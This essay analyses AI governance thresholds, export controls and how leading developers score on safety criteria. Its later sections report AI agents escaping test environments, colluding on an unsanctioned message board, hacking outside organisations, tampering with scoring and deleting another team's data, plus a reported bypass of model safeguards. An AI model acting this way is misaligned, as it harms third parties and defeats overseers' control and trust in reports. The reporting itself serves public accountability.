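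Revenue is harder to justify as a measure of danger. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid California's heavier duties. The better argument for the revenue threshold is that large companies can afford the paperwork. That is a good reason to excuse small developers from writing long reports, but a weaker reason to excuse them from managing catastrophic risks.

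The EU threshold applies regardless of nationality, although most of the developers above it are American or Chinese. The French company Mistral has probably crossed it too. The Act's timing, however, favours incumbents. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to meet the basic duties immediately. Transition periods like this are common, and the advantage is modest because leading developers replace their models often. But for two years a newcomer's first model could face duties that an older, more capable rival model did not.

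The American thresholds may not last. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. New York has also legislated on frontier models.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the companies it would cover. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

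The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

The Act binds all of these companies whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them an easier way to prove compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. Meta has to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information, as can xAI on transparency and copyright. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also take part in a taskforce that discusses how to apply the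 code.

Google and Meta are therefore subject to the same law but have to supply different proof that they comply. This doesn't look like a double standard, because any developer can sign the code and the regulator knows less about a company that follows its own method. It would become one if the AI Office accepted a signature as evidence of safety, or expected safer models from Meta than from Google. The office promised that during the code's first year it would treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. That promise put non-signatories at little disadvantage, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its first cases will show whether it treats signatories more leniently for the same breach.

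### The Frontier Model Forum

In the Frontier Model Forum, leading developers both set the membership criteria and judge who meets them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work together on safety research and practices. They announced that members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the forum's work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

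The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this means the forum's members raise its threshold whenever they release a better model. A developer whose models matched the founders' best from 2023 could therefore fail to qualify in 2026.

A narrow membership has a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and companies will share this more openly with a few peers than with everyone. But a developer just behind the frontier may need the warnings more than the members do, because it has fewer safety staff to find the problems itself.

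The requirement to show a "strong commitment" to safety leaves a lot to the members' judgement. The founding criteria set no minimum number of tests or safety staff, and they don't specify what happens to a member whose commitment weakens. This makes it hard to apply the self-application test to the forum. Exclusion currently does a company little harm, since no law requires a company to be a member to sell a model. It would do much more harm if governments began to treat membership as evidence of safety, as the World Internet Conference did when it gave countries credit for the bodies they belonged to.

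### The executive order on frontier models

The US government had no general system for reviewing new models until President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The government and the developer choose the partners together.

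The order is voluntary, rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model and gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The review period was reportedly 90 days before companies lobbied to reduce it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Developers therefore seem to have influenced the terms of their own review.

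The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. The agency also has an interest in the models. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, in cyber operations against adversaries.

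There is good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since publishing it could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents a developer from finding out whether the agency would have treated a rival's model the same way. The government could publish which developers had gone through the process without publishing the test, so that outsiders could at least look for patterns.

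### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, by letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. The rule applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

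The government's reasons were about security. According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anyone who did could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would benefit. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

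Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the public record gave the concern a factual basis but were more doubtful about the legal method. Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and it had never used the rules on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

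Anthropic examined the bypass and argued that it was narrow, amounting to asking the model to read code and identify flaws, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same and that cyber defenders did this routinely. If so, Commerce restricted one of several models with this ability, though the models may differ greatly in how serious the flaws they find are and how reliably they can exploit them. Comparing them would require results from the same test, and the government's test is classified.

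The history between the two sides is also grounds for suspicion. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label, and the two were still in court. On the other hand, officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter only when that failed, though Anthropic complained that they never told it why. A government that makes a request before issuing an order may treat two companies differently simply because one agreed to the request.

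### From G7 talks to a list of trusted partners

The first talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended without agreement. Lutnick joined them by telephone from the G7 summit in France. Chatham House describes attempts at the summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the letter ended that offer within days, although nobody had accused the EU of doing anything wrong.

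On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House. Fable 5 remained restricted, even though Anthropic considered it the better protected of the two models.

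Releasing the more dangerous model first makes sense if the aim is to let defenders repair critical systems before attackers get a similar model. That aim doesn't explain why every recipient was American. Hospitals and power companies in allied countries have the same need to fix their software, and attackers who break into one country's systems can often use them to reach another's. A government might reasonably start with organisations it already knows, but being known to the US government is a different criterion from being able to use the model safely, and nobody published which one applied.

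OpenAI limited its next models on the same day. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration had restricted both companies' models within two weeks, which weakens the suspicion that it was only punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI acted on a request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models already in use.

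These events also changed who chose the partners. When Anthropic first released Mythos in April, it chose which companies and agencies got access through its own programme, Project Glasswing. By the end of June, the government was approving the list.

### Withdrawal in return for commitments

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

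In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. That explanation leaves unclear what had changed. Anthropic might have fixed the safeguards, officials might have decided the original risk was smaller than they feared, or the promises might have been enough by themselves. Each would imply a different standard for the next developer.

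The three commitments are sensible, and any developer of a similar model could reasonably accept them, but as published they bind only Anthropic. They also cover its future models, so although the system is formally voluntary, Anthropic must keep them or risk a licence requirement. The executive order did not create such a requirement, but Commerce found a way to impose one through export law.

### A letter compared with a general rule

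In an emergency, a letter to one company has advantages over a general rule. Commerce can send it in a day, without drafting a definition that covers every similar model or telling attackers which weakness prompted the letter. It can also withdraw the letter quickly, as it did in June. A general rule written in a few days might have shut down harmless products along with dangerous ones.

The disadvantage of a letter is that it sets no threshold for other companies. Under a rule requiring a licence for any model above a set score on a particular test, Commerce would have had to restrict Anthropic's competitors if their models scored as highly. After the letter, a competitor could only guess whether its own model was similar enough to be restricted. The process also began with a complaint from another company, and without a common standard, officials have no obvious way to treat the next complaint,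 or one against that company, in the same way.

Commerce could use an emergency letter as a stopgap for the weeks it takes to write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control under a temporary export category, which would give all developers the same notice. The administration has moved only partly in this direction. It has a repeatable process under the executive order but has kept the contents of that process largely secret.

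### Unpublished criteria and open-weight models

In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework for reviewing models, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Hess also reported that the guidelines exempted open-weight models made by US companies. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.)

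That exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Anthropic could switch Mythos off when Commerce objected, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. Users can also remove its safeguards by retraining it. If an open-weight model and a closed one had the same ability to hack, the case for checking the open one before release would be stronger.

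The exemption could be defended on the grounds that American open-weight models may be too far behind the leading closed ones to reach the NSA's threshold, but models below the threshold need no exemption. The administration has also encouraged open-weight models to compete with China's, which many developers around the world use. That is a real policy aim, but it concerns market share, and the review is supposed to be about security. The EU's approach is more consistent, since an open-source model loses its exemption once it poses systemic risk.

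The criteria for trusted partners are no clearer. In *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, the technology news outlet The Information called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The Federation of American Scientists found in October that the designation still had no public criteria, so nobody could properly assess whether an organisation was eligible. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

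Early access matters commercially as well as for security. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can repair its software sooner and may find other uses for the model. A rejected bank can't tell whether it failed a test or lacked the right contacts, and the executive order gives it no right to find out. This would be true even if the selection were fair and every member were chosen because it runs important infrastructure.

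### Sorting by headquarters

The United States published its November 2026 rule on AI chips in full, so the unequal treatment is at least visible. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau normally writes the export rules it enforces.

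The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new licence requirements. One requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would exceed the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

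Under the second requirement, which covers purchases, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They don't need one if a qualifying buyer or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, provided that they report the transaction. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

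American officials had sorted companies by headquarters before. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule required licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other embargoed countries, and to their subsidiaries anywhere. That rule singled out companies from countries that Washington regards as threats. The November rule also burdens companies from countries on reasonably good terms with the United States, and spares American companies operating beside them.

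### The argument from diversion

The government argues that chips sent to these five countries are too likely to end up in China. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Lutnick determined that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) adds that Indonesian officials who inspected Megaspeed's subsidiary in their country found unused server racks with the processors missing.

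The region also has close commercial ties to China. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in the four South-East Asian countries is linked to Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. These figures mainly concern renting, a different problem from smuggling, but they show why Washington was worried about the region.

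The location of a company's headquarters could be relevant because American investigators and courts can reach a US parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. They can demand its records, fine it and prosecute its executives. On this view, the exemption favours companies that the United States can already police, and the reports provide some evidence that the chips stay where they should. The exemption is also limited, because an American company that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers still falls under the first requirement, in Malaysia or anywhere else.

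The objection is that the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how carefully it guards its chips. Two data centres in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, could have the same chips, customers and records of where every processor is, but one could have an American parent and the other a Malaysian parent. The American-owned centre could buy more chips without a licence, while the Malaysian-owned centre would have to apply for one. The Malaysian owner couldn't qualify by improving its security, just as India can't become a recognised nuclear power by improving its export controls.

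A sale can also change whether an operator needs licences, even if its conduct stays the same. Garcia Herrero reports that US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering sales. If one of these operators qualifies for the exemption and a Malaysian company buys it, the operator would then need licences for new chips at the same site.

The Megaspeed case supports tighter controls on chips more strongly than it supports trusting American companies, because Nvidia, which sold the chips, is American. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, brokered by a Megaspeed executive who had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned shortly before the rule appeared. The exemption covers American buyers and users rather than sellers, so the case doesn't show that the exemption will fail,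 but it does show that having headquarters in the United States doesn't guarantee careful checks. The scandal also took place in South-East Asia, so it doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list.

The countries have mostly responded cautiously. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and began talks with American officials. A Thai deputy minister told CNBC that her country did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia has a lot at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. American cloud companies may take over some of the space that Chinese tenants leave, and so benefit commercially from a security rule. Garcia Herrero lists this as a development to watch,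 since it is too early to know whether it will happen.

A more even-handed rule would exempt any data centre, whoever owned it, that reported its chips every month and let inspectors count them. American officials could reply that inspections abroad need another government's permission and that a false report from a foreign company is harder to punish. That is a fair reason to ask for more evidence, such as a financial bond or unannounced visits, but it doesn't explain why no amount of evidence would earn the exemption. Commerce issued the rule without prior notice or comment, so foreign companies couldn't make this argument beforehand. They can submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

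## Whether the leading AI companies meet the criteria

A regime can also judge AI developers by what they do. Existing laws and proposals suggest five criteria: containing models during tests, keeping published commitments, having low rates of misbehaviour, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and allowing outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had containment failures in 2026. Their results on the other four criteria depend heavily on who measures them and where the threshold is set.

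### Containment during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that he and two other outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish account of the same investigation, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

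OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, then searched 481 million records without finding another of similar severity. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

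Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It changed its mind after a fuller investigation found that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

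Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

A criterion that allowed no such incidents would therefore exclude four of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by May 2024, including three of its four founders. A regime could reasonably distinguish between the incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and worked together for days, whereas each of Anthropic's acted alone over a connection that should not have been open, and one stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But these are differences in severity, and a regime that excused the milder failures would have to excuse them for applicants too.

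The known incidents are the ones that somebody looked for. A developer that never searches its test records has nothing to disclose, so it would appear to pass. Refusing every company with a known incident would favor the developers that search least, unless the regime required all of them to search in the same way.

### Scores on published commitments

Three studies have graded companies on their safety promises and practices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company points only for indicators that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions. The whole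 team settled the rest by discussion.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but only 12 companies had published one. The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored those 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

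The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | White House promises (end of 2024) | Seoul framework (2025) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
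| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | None published | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | None published | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | None published | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | None published | F (0.33) |

With a pass mark of 50%, all six companies with a White House score in the table would pass on their White House promises and fail on their Seoul frameworks. The main reason is that Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately demanding benchmark, on which a company that copied the best part of every published framework would score only 54%. They also marked down vague wording such as "may consider", while Wang and colleagues gave credit for reasonable steps towards vague promises.

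The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest White House scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. Membership helped with one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but a single indicator is worth only about three percentage points, so this explains little of the gap. The forum's members documented more of what they had promised, which could mean that they are safer or that large companies with policy departments publish more.

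The safety index also rewards disclosure by giving companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Their answers may have helped them by giving the graders evidence that was missing for the other companies, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Stelling and colleagues have a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

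Grades have mostly fallen since the December edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta has a higher score now. The July 2026 grades predate the disclosure of the containment failures.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside the company in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan,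 Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's point is serious, because a rule with a severe penalty gives testers a reason to find nothing. Kaplan's is plausible too, since a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But every developer has competitors, so a regime that accepted competition as Anthropic's excuse for failing a criterion would have to accept it from every applicant.

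The experts behind the safety index urged Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

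Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, also criticizes Anthropic for publishing a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic's detailed policy therefore remained voluntary, and the document that the law enforces contained few firm obligations. An auditor checking Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find that it complied.

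### Disputed and broken promises

Other companies, according to their critics, have broken promises that remain in place. In August 2025 xAI published a policy that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. About a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, treated the release as a plain violation.

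OpenAI's case is less clear. The Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, two critics told Fortune that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's highest danger level, "critical". At that level, the framework requires particular safeguards before development can continue.

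In both disputes the company wrote the promise and was the first to interpret it. A criterion that only requires companies to keep their commitments also favours those that promise little. DeepSeek, for example, cannot breach a framework because it has not published one. To compare developers fairly, a regime would have to set the minimum content of every framework and specify who interprets the wording.

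### Cheating rates and the choice of threshold

Rates of misbehaviour look more objective because a tester can give every model the same tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

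Small cases like this could matter for admission if they predict worse behaviour, as Cawley (2026) argues in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic researchers found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

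No regime has adopted Gray Swan's test as an admission criterion. If one did, five models would have the following results. A model passes if it cheats no more often than the limit allows.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
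| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If the regime judged each company by its best result, a 1% limit would admit only OpenAI. A 5% limit would add Anthropic, and a 10% limit would add Google. Nothing in the data justifies one of these limits over the others, so a committee that had already seen the results could set the limit to admit the companies it wanted.

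If every model had to pass, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cause Google to fail at all three limits. The limit would have to rise to 62.8% for Google to pass, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 would then pass too. If the Frontier Model Forum required every model to meet the 10% limit but kept Google and turned SpaceXAI away, the tolerance gap would be 1/1 − 0/1 = 1.

Judging a company only by its best model would let it qualify with one carefully developed model while selling a recklessly developed one to millions of people, but counting every model could penalise it for an old product that few people still use. A regime could avoid this problem by licensing models individually, for example by admitting Gemini 4 Neon and refusing Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it would still have to decide whether Google should have a vote on the rules.

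Chance could also decide close cases. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would complete 125 runs, so each run would count for 0.8 percentage points. Two more instances of cheating would then put Claude Fable 5.2 over the 5% limit.

Another test could reverse the order of the companies. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported how often five models had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of between 11.4% and 14.1% of runs for OpenAI's three models, compared with 9.1% and 7.8% for Anthropic's two. With a 10% limit, both of Anthropic's models would have passed and all three of OpenAI's would have failed. These models were older than the ones Gray Swan ranked highest, so OpenAI may have improved since. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the software that looks for cheating can miss some of it.

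A model's instructions also affect how often it cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. Whether the models as a group met a 10% limit would therefore depend on the instructions used. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own counts show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model.

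### Secured weights and outside evaluation

Leading companies have published very little about how they protect their weights. The Seoul signatories promised security measures for them, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and so did the companies that made promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues used three indicators for the White House promise: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, and nobody met all of them. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average was 17%. (The main text of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

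A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so the promise was a poor fit for them. A regime meant to prevent theft would need inspectors who could see the measures in confidence.

Outside evaluation also varies too much for a yes-or-no answer. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI allowed two METR employees and Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety organisation, to work at its offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the three investigators' statement that,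 except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that lasts at least eight weeks and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

Both companies could truthfully report that outsiders had investigated them, but Anthropic agreed to much more scrutiny. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have even more access, including the ability to search training data for earlier incidents. Testing before release also has limits, as Anthropic admits that its own checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's.

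### Chinese developers on the same criteria

There is less evidence about Chinese companies, and most of it is unfavourable. In the July 2026 safety index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− and DeepSeek received an F. None of the three had published a safety framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised to do so by signing the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. But Stelling and colleagues also list the French company Mistral and the American company Inflection among the signatories that had not published a framework.

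The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cautioned in its July edition that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so its companies had less need to regulate themselves. The 2026 reviewers were less sympathetic and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". A regime could accept national law in place of a company framework if the law covered the same risks. It would then have to consider the same argument from Mistral, which came last and is subject to the EU's AI Act.

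Chinese developers have made domestic AI Safety Commitments that mirror the ones made at Seoul, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A fair comparison would score companies on both sets of commitments.

In Gray Swan's test, openly downloadable models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst. The two worst results came from SpaceXAI and Google. A limit of 10% would exclude developers from both countries, so nationality would be a poor substitute for the test.

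Moonshot has also taken a precaution that a regime might want to reward. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, but the model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%. The precaution would have brought the model under a limit of 85% on this test, but not under a limit of 50%.

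*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. But Moonshot still fails any criterion that requires developers to keep weights secure, as does Nvidia with the models it releases. The US government reportedly exempts American open-weight models from its review, so it could justify counting open weights against Moonshot only with evidence that Moonshot's models were more dangerous.

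### Lawsuits and inquiries

The containment failures had legal consequences, though the main American safety law played little part at first. The Hugging Face attack did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models still in training. An expert told Fortune that the request might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. The proposal could do both, and it would be fairer if OpenAI had to meet the new requirements on the same date as everyone else.

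California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet ruled on that argument. All four companies with known incidents are based in California, so location doesn't explain why the state began with OpenAI. The scale of the attack might explain it, since hundreds of agents took part over several days.

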